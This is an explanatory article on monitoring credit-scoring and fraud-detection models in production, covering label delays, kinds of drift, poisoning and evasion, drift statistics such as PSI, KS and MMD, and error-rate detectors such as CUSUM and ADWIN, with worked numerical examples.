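# Monitoring credit and fraud models in production for drift, data poisoning and adversarial attacks

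## How credit and fraud models work in production, and how they fail

Banks, lenders and payment firms use machine-learning models to decide who gets credit and which payments to stop. A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. A fraud model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Developers train both on past cases with known outcomes, then put them into production, where they handle live applications and transactions. Customers, the economy and criminals' methods keep changing, so a model that worked well at launch can become unreliable even while the software runs normally. Monitoring means checking whether the model is still reliable. This is unusually hard in finance because the outcomes that show whether a prediction was right arrive late, and in some cases never arrive at all.

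### From a card payment to a fraud label

A raw card payment contains little information. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, lists the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. To judge whether a purchase is unusual, the system computes features, which are numbers that put the payment in context, such as the customer's average spending or the number of payments that day.

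*Baseline fraud detection system*, part of the online textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook*, shows how a model scores a payment, using simulated data. Customer 2765 pays 42.32 at terminal 2747 just after midnight on 8 August 2018. Over a 30-day window, the customer has made 120 payments averaging 64.61, and the terminal has taken 31 payments, with a recorded fraud risk of zero. The model can draw on 15 such features. It is a small decision tree, which sorts payments into groups through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The tree put this payment in a group that had 66,734 payments in the training data, 236 of them fraudulent. The payment's score is 236 divided by 66,734, an estimated fraud probability of about 0.35%. The payment was genuine. Production models are far larger, but they also output a score of this kind.

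A threshold turns the score into a decision. In *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, the system accepts the payment, declines it, or sends it to an analyst for manual review. Some firms instead fix the share of traffic they intervene on. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at the payment company Ant International that intervenes on the riskiest 0.5% of traffic. The share is small because every intervention adds friction for legitimate customers. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds. Retrieving the customer's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes 47 on average.

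The model rarely works alone. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes thousands of business rules that run in tens of milliseconds, alongside several models for every transaction. Flinter (2026) reports in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* that the company maintains thousands of models. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status, and simple rules then block the most obvious frauds. The model scores only the payments that pass both checks, and investigators call the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones. This matters for monitoring because a new blocking rule changes the mix of payments that reaches the model, even if no customer or fraudster has changed their behaviour.

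The label arrives last and, in online commerce, is often a chargeback. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) defines a chargeback as a return of funds to the cardholder that the card-issuing bank initiates. Chargebacks take time because the cardholder first has to notice the fraud and dispute the payment. Han and colleagues examined the fraud labels that Ant International had received by late October for payments made in April and May 2026. About 66% of those labels had arrived within 30 days, 94% within 90 days and 98% within 120. The true delays are somewhat longer, since the count leaves out labels that had not yet arrived. Investigators' verdicts arrive sooner but cover few payments. If nobody disputes a payment, the system eventually records it as genuine by default, so some undiscovered frauds enter the training data labelled as genuine.

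### From a loan application to a repayment record

A loan application goes through the same steps more slowly. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for US bank examiners with text dating from 2007, describes the traditional scorecard. The lender combines data from the application form, such as income and time with the current employer, with a credit bureau's record of past payments and debts. It assigns points to each item and approves applicants whose total reaches the cut-off. At some banks, a person decides when the total is borderline.

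Points only rank applicants. To turn them into probabilities, the lender calibrates the scorecard by matching each range of points to the default rate observed among borrowers in that range. Machine-learning models usually output a probability directly. A higher probability of default means higher risk, unlike a credit bureau score, where a higher number means lower risk.

The label depends on what the lender counts as a default. For borrowers with good credit histories, a common definition of a "bad" account includes payments at least 90 days late, so even the fastest default takes more than three months to appear. FICO scores, the best-known US credit bureau scores, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. A lender that uses the same window must wait until the end of 2026 for full results on loans it approved at the end of 2024.

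### Late labels and missing labels

The label delay is the time between a decision and its label. It leaves a stretch of recent decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls a blind period. This period can last weeks or months for a fraud team and a year or two for a credit team. The decisions in it are also the ones that matter most for spotting a new problem, because they are the most recent.

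A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Han and colleagues note that blocked payments cannot produce chargebacks, so a correct block and a mistaken one can leave the same record. Labels that exist only for cases the system let through or investigated are called selective labels, and they distort both training and testing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a test on accepted borrowers covers only the applicants the lender already considered least risky, so it overstates how well the model would do on everyone who applies.

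The severity of the problem depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it relied only on the features in the model, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features carry the same risk, and statistical corrections can work, at least where the two groups overlap. But if a loan officer rejected people because of a court judgment that the model's features do not include, the rejected applicants are riskier than accepted applicants with the same features, and reweighting the accepted cases cannot correct for the difference.

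The most direct way to learn the outcomes of cases a model would reject is to let some of them through. Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of loans that a lender approved at random. Ant International ran its fraud models on payments to small merchants for eight weeks in 2026 without acting on the scores, so that it could get labels even for the payments the models rated riskiest. Both approaches cost money, and the FDIC manual describes lending to applicants who would otherwise be rejected, purely to improve a model, as prohibitively expensive.

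### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for the features of a case and Y for its outcome, with Y = 1 for a fraud or default and Y = 0 otherwise. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Drift is any change in this distribution over time. Formally, Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, compare the distribution at time t with the one at a later time t + w and define drift as P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_t+w(X, Y). Two ways of splitting the joint distribution help to locate the change:

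P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Here P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y | X) is the risk of a case with given inputs, and P(Y) is the overall rate of fraud or default. P(X | Y) describes what frauds and genuine cases typically look like.

| Type of drift | What changes | Credit example | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs changes, while the risk at given inputs stays the same | A lender starts advertising to students, and more applicants have short credit histories | Customers make more and larger purchases before Christmas |
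| Concept drift | The risk at given inputs changes | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with large variable-rate debts default more often than similar borrowers did a year earlier | Fraudsters move to small supermarket purchases, which used to be almost always genuine |
| Prior shift | The overall rate of default or fraud changes | A large local employer closes and defaults double, although the defaulters resemble earlier ones | A data breach doubles the number of frauds, although criminals use the stolen cards much as before |

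The terminology varies. For example, Khan and Sadaoui use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, "real drift" for a change in P(Y | X), and "virtual drift" for covariate shift.

A monitoring team can detect covariate shift from the inputs, which are available immediately. Concept drift may not show up there, because if P(X) stays the same and only the outcomes change, no test of the inputs alone can detect the change. When Solozobov injected artificial drift into a public data set of about 590,000 transactions, a monitor that worked without labels caught covariate shift in every test window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to produce this kind of concept drift, since they profit from payments that look ordinary.

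Prior shift overlaps with the other types. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is fraudulent equal the overall odds of fraud multiplied by how many times more common its features are among frauds than among genuine payments. If the overall fraud rate rises from 0.4% to 0.8% and that multiplier stays the same, the odds roughly double for every payment, and one that used to have a 10% chance of being fraudulent now has a chance of about 18%. The old scores still rank payments in the right order, but they are all too low. If defaults rose in the same way, a lender that sets interest rates from its scores would lose money even though its model ranks applicants as well as before.

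Whether a shift counts as a change in inputs or as concept drift also depends on the model's features. A large purchase of electronics may be less suspicious in December than in June. The arrival of December is a change in inputs if the model has a feature for the time of year, and concept drift if it doesn't, because the same inputs then carry a different risk.

### Poisoning, evasion and data faults

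Drift is a change in the data, whatever the cause. It can come from something innocent, such as Christmas shopping, or from an attack or a mistake. Attacks and mistakes enter the pipeline at different points.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training records or labels so that the next version of the model makes errors that suit the attacker. One possible route is the default rule that labels undisputed payments as genuine. A criminal group could make many small payments between accounts it controls and dispute none of them. Retraining on those payments would then lower the fraud scores of later payments that fit the same pattern.

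In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the input at scoring time until the model gives the decision they want. Han and colleagues describe a user who was rejected, tried again with a new card on the same device, and was rejected again. The user then changed both the card and the device, and this third attempt, 120 seconds after the first, succeeded. A loan applicant who overstates income to get past the cut-off is doing much the same thing.

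A data fault is an unintended error somewhere between the source of the data and the model. The FDIC manual gives an example from credit bureaus. If a bank fails to report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. For a customer with a $10,000 limit, a current balance of $2,000 and a highest past balance of $2,500, the calculated share of credit in use jumps from 20% to 80%, which makes the customer look like a much worse risk. Such a fault can affect live decisions and contaminate the next training set.

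An attack can fit more than one category. Criminals sometimes "warm" an account by building up a routine-looking history before they misuse it. This is evasion, because it shapes the features that the model will later receive. But if that history enters the training data as an example of genuine behaviour, it can also weaken the next model.

### Why accuracy says little about a fraud model

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a fraud model because fraud is rare. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a fraud rate of 3%, and the problem is worse at lower rates. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments, of which 400, or 0.4%, are fraudulent. A model that approves every payment is right 99,600 times, so its accuracy is 99.6% even though it stops no fraud.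 A model that flags 1,000 payments and catches 300 of the 400 frauds raises 700 false alarms and misses 100 frauds. Its accuracy is 99.2%, lower than that of the model that approves everything.

Other measures describe the second model better:

- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.
- Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags: 300 out of 400, or 75%.
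- False positives are the genuine payments that the model flags by mistake. The 700 in this example make up 0.7% of all genuine payments, a figure known as the false positive rate.
- The share of fraud value caught counts money instead of cases.

The last measure can differ greatly from recall. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was worth €76. At that average, the 400 frauds total €30,400. If the 300 that the model catches average €40, it stops €12,000, or 39% of the money, even though its recall is 75%.

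Fraud rates are often well below 0.4%. The EBA and ECB report that 0.015% of all card payments by number were fraudulent in 2024, and 0.068% of remote ones, such as online purchases. The European e-commerce data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied had a fraud rate of about 0.2%. Precision depends heavily on the fraud rate. If the model above kept the same recall and false positive rate while fraud fell from 0.4% to 0.068% of payments, its precision would drop from 30% to about 7%. A team that tracked only precision might conclude that the model had broken, when only the fraud rate had changed.

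The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Credit teams often report the same information as a Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. AUC can mislead a fraud team because it covers the whole ranking, while the team acts only on the highest scores. Han and colleagues compared two versions of their model on a digital wallet business. The version with the higher AUC (0.921 against 0.915) caught 16% of fraud within the 0.5% budget, while the other caught 25%. They trained each version only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a second comparison with more labels found a difference in the same direction.

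All of these measures depend on the labels. A fraud that the model misses and nobody later discovers counts as a correct approval, which makes recall look higher than it is.

### What a monitor has to find out

Suppose the share of payments scoring above the fraud threshold falls from 1% to 0.6% over a weekend. The team that runs the model has four questions to answer.

Comparing current data and scores with a reference period can show within hours whether something has changed beyond ordinary variation. The population stability index (PSI) is a standard measure for this comparison in credit scoring. Finding out whether the change is harmful can take longer. Fewer alerts, for example, could mean less fraud or the same amount of fraud with lower scores, and the chargebacks that would distinguish the two may not arrive for weeks. Many shifts are harmless, and Solozobov warns that false alarms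 erode trust in monitoring and lead to unnecessary retraining.

The third question is what caused the drop. A holiday, a new blocking rule, a missing data feed and a successful evasion attack could all produce the same one. The last question is what the team should do, which depends heavily on the cause. Retraining on recent data can help after a lasting change in customer behaviour. It does not repair a broken feed, and if someone has poisoned the recent data, retraining builds the attack into the next model.

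## Comparing current data with the training data

To check for drift without waiting for labels, a team compares a reference sample, usually the training data, with a current sample, such as yesterday's payments or this month's applications. A statistic measures the difference between them. The hard part is deciding how large a difference matters, because two samples never match exactly, even when nothing has changed.

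### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares two histograms. The team divides the range of a feature or score into bins, often so that each bin holds the same share of the reference sample. If e is a bin's share of the reference sample (the expected share) and a is its share of the current sample (the actual share), then

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where the sum runs over all the bins. A bin whose share is unchanged contributes zero. Any other bin contributes a positive amount, because (a − e) and ln(a / e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

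Suppose a lender split its applicants into ten equal bands when it built its scorecard, on which more points mean lower risk. This month's applicants look different:

| Credit score | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | 10% | 18% | 0.0470 |
| 580–609 | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |
| 610–629 | 10% | 12% | 0.0036 |
| 630–649 | 10% | 11% | 0.0010 |
| 650–664 | 10% | 10% | 0.0000 |
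| 665–679 | 10% | 9% | 0.0011 |
| 680–699 | 10% | 8% | 0.0045 |
| 700–719 | 10% | 7% | 0.0107 |
| 720–749 | 10% | 6% | 0.0204 |
| 750 and over | 10% | 4% | 0.0550 |

The PSI is 0.164, and more than half of it comes from the top and bottom bands. The three lowest bands now hold 45% of applicants instead of 30%. The lender may be attracting riskier applicants whom the model scores correctly, so this shift alone does not mean the scores are wrong.

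Lenders need to check individual features as well as the score. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that two features can shift in ways that offset each other, leaving the average predicted risk unchanged. It also recommends testing the data before binning, since PSI does not detect shifts within a bin.

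*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual PSI thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the lender has to rebuild the model. Others set the upper threshold at 0.2, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls a PSI above 0.2 the common industry heuristic for drift.

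The example's PSI of 0.164 falls in the middle range either way. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) notes that banks use these thresholds without reference to error rates, even though a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or a Federal Reserve audit.

### How much PSI chance alone produces

When a and e are close, ln(a / e) is approximately (a − e) / e, so each bin contributes about (a − e)² / e. That is the term in Pearson's chi-square test, a standard test of whether observed counts match expected ones, apart from a factor for sample size. PSI therefore has a known distribution when nothing has changed. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, state it as

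PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

where n and m are the sizes of the current and reference samples and B is the number of bins. The chi-square variable averages B − 1. With ten bins, 50 current cases and a very large reference sample, the average PSI is therefore 9/50, or 0.18, with no drift at all. If the 0.164 in the example came from 50 applicants, it would be slightly less than chance produces on average.

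In large samples, by contrast, the traditional rule can miss real changes. With 10,000 cases in each sample and no drift, the average PSI is 0.0018, and the chance of reaching 0.01 is about one in ten million. A PSI of 0.01 is therefore near-certain evidence of a change, although it is only a tenth of the traditional threshold for investigation.

Potgieter and colleagues checked the fixed thresholds by simulation. With ten bins, 50 cases and no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of runs. The formula predicts 19%, but it is only approximate in small samples. With 100 cases, PSI reached 0.25 in 0.9% of runs. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. In samples of 500, the index almost never reached 0.25, because a larger sample brings the estimate closer to 0.1. They treat this as a failure to detect the shift, but it is a failure only if a shift of that size matters to the lender.

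Their examples from a large South African financial firm show both problems. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers, the lender expected 10 people in each of five risk categories but found 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.310, high enough to call for a rebuild under Lewis's rule. In a portfolio of 10,000 with 20 categories, the counts ranged from 390 to 600 where the lender expected 500. Chance is very unlikely to explain differences that large, but the PSI was only 0.015.

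One solution is to let the threshold depend on the sample size. eBay does this to check that its online experiments split users evenly. On 306 sound experiments, Nie and colleagues' PSI test raised no false alarms, while Pearson's test raised 31. Part of the advantage came from treating the intended even split as if it were a second random sample of the same size, which doubled the value needed for an alert.

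A sample-size threshold tests whether a shift is real, but a real shift can still be trivial. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. If nothing had changed, the probability of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be 0.15%, so a significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change, though few lenders would care about the difference. They suggest also reporting the overlap, the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. The overlap is 99.5% here and 84% in the credit-score example, and it is much easier to explain to a credit committee than a PSI.

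Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether the shift exceeds a tolerance that the lender chooses in advance. This is a better test, but their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, it is about 0.15 percentage points per category, or 15 borrowers out of an expected 500. At that tolerance, the method gave its most serious rating to a portfolio with a PSI of 0.0045. A lender that wants the tolerance to reflect business risk has to choose it on that basis, for example two percentage points per category.

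PSI is also unreliable when a bin is nearly empty. If a category disappears, the logarithm becomes infinite. Software often replaces the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a bin that held 1% of cases empties, it adds about 0.05 to the PSI when the substitute is 0.0001 and 0.09 when it is 0.000001.

### Other ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not require bins. For every value of a feature, it compares the share of each sample at or below that value and takes the largest gap. In the credit-score example, 56% of current applicants score below 650, against 40% at development, so the gap is 0.16. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance with 10,000 applicants, but with 50 it is not significant at the 1% level. The test is poor at detecting differences at the extremes of a distribution, where the cumulative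 shares of both samples approach 0% or 100%. It also needs values with a natural order, so it does not suit a feature such as whether a customer applied online, by phone or in a branch.

Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when a category is empty because it compares each sample with the average of the two. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, but is less sensitive than PSI. For the credit-score example it is 0.020, about an eighth of the PSI, so a team that switches from PSI but keeps its thresholds will miss most shifts.

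PSI and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not measure how far cases have moved, so an applicant who drops one band counts the same as one who drops nine. Wasserstein distance measures this as the smallest average distance cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 1.12 bands per applicant. If every applicant's income rises by €1,000, the Wasserstein distance for income is €1,000. The result is in the feature's own units, so a team cannot use one threshold for income, age and number of cards. A few enormous values can also dominate the result.

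Teams normally apply all of these methods to one feature at a time, so the methods miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high incomes and half ask for large loans. In the training data, the high earners asked for the large loans, but now the low earners do. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so every one-feature comparison gives zero, even though the lender now faces much riskier applications. For this reason, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) proposes testing the joint distribution of many features in large e-commerce systems.

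Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such joint test. It uses a function, called a kernel, that gives a similarity close to 1 for two nearly identical cases and close to 0 for two very different ones. The squared MMD is

average similarity between pairs of old cases + average similarity between pairs of new cases − 2 × average similarity between an old and a new case

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the three parts cancel, apart from sampling noise. To judge significance, the software pools the old and new cases, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a split gives a value at least as large as the real one. The result depends on how the kernel measures similarity. If it covers 100 features and only one has changed, the other 99 can hide the change.

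### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

Another joint test trains a classifier to tell reference cases, labeled 0, from current cases, labeled 1, and then tests it on cases it has not seen. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier's AUC stays near 0.5. A higher AUC means the data has changed, and the team can start investigating with the features the classifier relies on.

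Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) give an early example from payments in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*. They compared face-to-face card payments in Belgium across the 92 days from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify which day a payment came from. They used 20,000 payments from each day for training and another 5,000 from each for testing. They then grouped the days that the model could not easily tell apart.

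The days fell into four groups that closely matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. Much of the day-to-day drift was therefore predictable. A monitor that compares every day with the training-period average may raise an alarm each Sunday. Comparing Sundays with earlier Sundays avoids this. When Lucas and colleagues added the type of day to a fraud model as a feature, detection improved only slightly. The area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average but fell in two of the five test weeks.

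A classifier can also tell old data from new using differences that the credit or fraud model doesn't depend on. For example, if the data include a transaction number that rises over time, the classifier can separate old from new perfectly even when customers behave exactly as before. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* lists checks for such columns, and for columns that have gone empty or constant because of a problem upstream.

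All of these comparisons are poor at detecting a change in fraud itself. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a complete change in what fraud looks like alters at most 0.1% of the data. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on synthetic data, some of it modelled on loans. The detectors found no drift when the class imbalance was more extreme than one case to two, and fraud is hundreds of times rarer than that. These comparisons also cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

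### Five detectors over 30 simulated days

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested how often common drift detectors raise false alarms when run daily. Singh drew 30 daily batches at random from a fixed set of about 30,000 records, so there was no drift to find, and repeated the experiment five times. PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, and the classifier raised an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. The fifth detector, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the difference between two distributions directly.

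Singh then gradually increased the ages in the data by up to 20 years over ten days and measured the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm. These tests used batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batch of 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batch of 200 | Drift days detected, 10-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 66% | 84% |
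| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 68% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 48% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI result at a batch of 50 matches the sampling formula. Without drift, a ten-bin feature has a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so with 14 such features at least one will do so almost every day. At a batch of 100, the formula predicts alarms on about 22% of days, but Singh found them on 97%. Rare values that leave some bins nearly empty are a likely cause. A team that calculates a safe batch size from the formula should therefore also test it on its own data.

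MMD missed even the 20-year shift. Singh blames the default kernel settings. The scale of the data may also have contributed, since Singh does not mention rescaling when describing the data preparation. One column holds census weights in the hundreds of thousands, which are far larger than a 20-year difference in age.

The study is clearly limited as evidence about finance because it uses the Adult Income data, from a US census survey, and its only drift is an artificial change in one feature. The KS results are also hard to explain. Fourteen independent tests at a 5% error rate should produce at least one false alarm on about 15 of 30 days, and a single test should produce one on about 1.5 days. Singh found false alarms on only 0.2 to 0.4 days. Repeated values in the data make the test less likely to raise an alarm, and the software may have applied a correction by default.

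Singh also reports that correcting for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without the correction. The corrected error rate was 0.007, whereas dividing 0.05 by 14 gives 0.0036. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed PSI threshold fails in small batches, but it does not show how well the correction works or that KS would raise as few false alarms in a bank.

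### Fifty false alerts a day

Suppose a bank runs 50 models with 100 features each and tests every feature daily. If each of these 5,000 tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the bank gets 50 false alerts a day on average when nothing has changed. Correlation between features does not change the average, but it makes false alerts arrive in clusters, which look more convincing than isolated ones.

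Even a single model can produce frequent false alerts. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposed system for detecting fraudulent business cheque deposits, suggests a retraining alert when a KS test on key features gives a p-value below 0.01. With 20 independent features tested daily, there would be an 18% chance of at least one false alert each day. Staff must approve the retraining, so they would have to spend time reviewing each false alert before it could lead to an unnecessary new model.

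The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alert at 1% a day, the bank would require a p-value below 0.01/5,000, or 0.000002. This stricter threshold misses smaller shifts. For a ten-bin feature and a large reference sample, the PSI needed for an alert roughly doubles, from 0.0022 to 0.0043 in a batch of 10,000 and from 0.11 to 0.22 in a batch of 200. The change would make little difference to a large card issuer, but a small business lender could miss a shift it needed to know about.

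False-discovery-rate control is less strict because it limits the expected share of alerts that are false, rather than the chance of any false alert. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts all N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/N, where q is the acceptable share of false alerts. It then flags the k features with the smallest p-values. Suppose 40 of the 5,000 features have shifted strongly and q is 10%. The cut-off is about 0.0009, and the team gets around 44 alerts, of which about four are false. On a day when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alert is still up to 10%. These guarantees hold when the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive correlation.

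Some systems avoid thousands of tests by combining drift across the features into one number. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of lending models, averages the KS gap over the numeric features and the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the categorical ones. This reduces the number of alerts, but it can hide a serious fault. If the KS gap for one of 100 numeric features rises by 0.3 and the others do not change, the average KS gap rises by only 0.003.

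Neither Bonferroni nor Benjamini–Hochberg filters out shifts that are real but too small to matter, and in large samples these can outnumber the false alarms. It therefore makes sense to send an alert only when the p-value is still significant after correction and the shift exceeds a minimum size the team has chosen for that feature.

### Measured drift in lending data

*CredWise* (2026), an academic prototype for credit decisions, trained a default model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and then used PSI to measure how the features had changed in 2017 and 2018. PSI for the share of revolving credit in use rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, and PSI for the interest rate rose from 0.07 to 0.15. The other ten reported features stayed below 0.1 in both years.

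The model ranked borrowers as well in 2018 as in 2017, with an AUC of 0.711 against 0.709, even though the 0.33 would have been grounds for rebuilding it under Lewis's rule. The PR-AUC fell from 0.41 to 0.30, but PR-AUC drops when defaults become rarer, and the published precision and recall figures imply that the default rate fell from about 23% to 16%. Lenders set interest rates themselves, so the rise in PSI for the interest rate may reflect new pricing as much as new borrowers.

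The features with a low PSI had also changed. The 2018 test set contained 56,311 loans, so chance alone would give a ten-bin PSI of about 0.00016 against a large reference sample. The PSI for annual income was 0.0097, about 60 times higher. Almost every feature had drifted according to a significance test, and two had drifted according to the traditional PSI thresholds, but the model's AUC was no worse. One data set cannot show how often large input drift is harmless, but it is enough to show that a PSI above 0.25 should not trigger retraining by itself.

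### When the model reads raw transactions

Comparing features one by one relies on the people who monitor them knowing what each one means. Some newer models instead turn a customer's raw transactions into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model has learned as a summary of the customer's behaviour. No single number has an obvious meaning such as income or age. Retraining the part of the model that produces embeddings can also change the numbers completely, even if customers behave as before, so old and new embeddings are comparable only if the same version produced both.

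*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes such a system in production. Its model, nuFormer, combines embeddings of transactions with conventional features such as credit bureau scores, and it informs credit decisions for more than 100 million users. The paper describes drift monitoring of the model's inputs rather than the embedding. The monitoring compares every raw field, including amounts, timestamps and description text, with data from the training period. It also tracks overall behaviour, such as daily transaction counts, transactions per user and total spending.

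This is the same kind of comparison as before, made earlier in the pipeline. Staff can understand an alert about transaction descriptions, unlike one about the 400th number in an embedding. But separate checks on raw fields can miss a change in the order or combination of transactions, which is the information such a model is designed to use. A classifier or MMD test on embeddings from a fixed version of the model could detect such changes, although its alerts would be harder to interpret.

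*CADENCE* (2026), which presents a model that forecasts a business's next transactions to help lenders assess its cash flow, recommends monitoring the number of predictions and the errors in their timing, as well as the distributions of features. Timing errors are especially useful because the team can compute them as soon as the next transaction arrives, without waiting to see whether the business defaults.

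## Measuring errors when the outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, a team can count a model's errors directly instead of looking for warning signs in its inputs. The team then has to tell a real rise in errors from ordinary variation, using labels that come late and cover only some cases.

### Detecting a rise in errors

Suppose investigators check 100 fraud alerts a day and normally find 40 false alarms. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. A rule that reacts only when the count reaches 55, three standard deviations above normal, can miss a smaller rise that lasts for weeks.

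The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which dates from 1954, carries each day's excess forward:

S_t = max(0, S_t−1 + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the day's count, μ is the normal count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The method raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. With μ = 40, k = 5 and h = 30, eight days might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
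| False alarms | 42 | 37 | 49 | 43 | 52 | 50 | 54 | 53 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 31 |

No single day reaches 55, but S passes 30 on day 8. Because S cannot fall below zero, a run of good days does not delay a later alarm. The Page–Hinkley test works the same way but replaces μ with the average of all the counts so far, which helps when nobody knows the normal rate. However, a slow deterioration also raises the average, so the test can miss it.

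The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p since the last reset and its standard deviation σ, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) after n cases. It stores the values p_min and σ_min from when p + σ was lowest. In the version Khan and Sadaoui give, DDM issues a warning when p + σ reaches p_min + 2σ_min and declares drift at p_min + 3σ_min. Because p averages every case since the reset, a long stable history slows detection. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, DDM needs about 240 more cases to declare drift. After 100,000 cases, it needs about 1,900. The variant RDDM discards old cases for this reason.

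ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and compares an older part with a newer part. It signals drift if their average error rates differ by more than

ε = √( (1/2m) × ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n is the length of the whole window, n_old and n_new are the lengths of its parts, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 2,000 cases split in half and δ = 0.002, ε is 0.123, so the error rate has to change by 12 percentage points.

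That is a serious problem for fraud detection. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that suddenly misses every fraud raises the overall error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. By this formula, ADWIN would need about 12 million payments to detect the change. Versions that use the variance of the errors need far fewer, but it is still better to monitor errors among frauds or among alerts than among all payments.

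Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detectors, but only on data sets with balanced classes, so their comparison does not test this problem. Even so, the results varied greatly between data sets. Among the detectors that treat errors like faults on a production line, one based on Fisher's exact test did best on synthetic data with sudden drift and worst on two real data sets.

### Why daily testing needs a different kind of test

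Solozobov notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A monitoring team checks the model whenever new labels arrive, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated 36 months of separate 95% intervals for a model that had not changed. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of runs, close to 0.95^36, which is about 16%. A team that raised an alarm whenever an interval missed the true value would therefore have had a more than 80% chance of at least one false alarm in three years.

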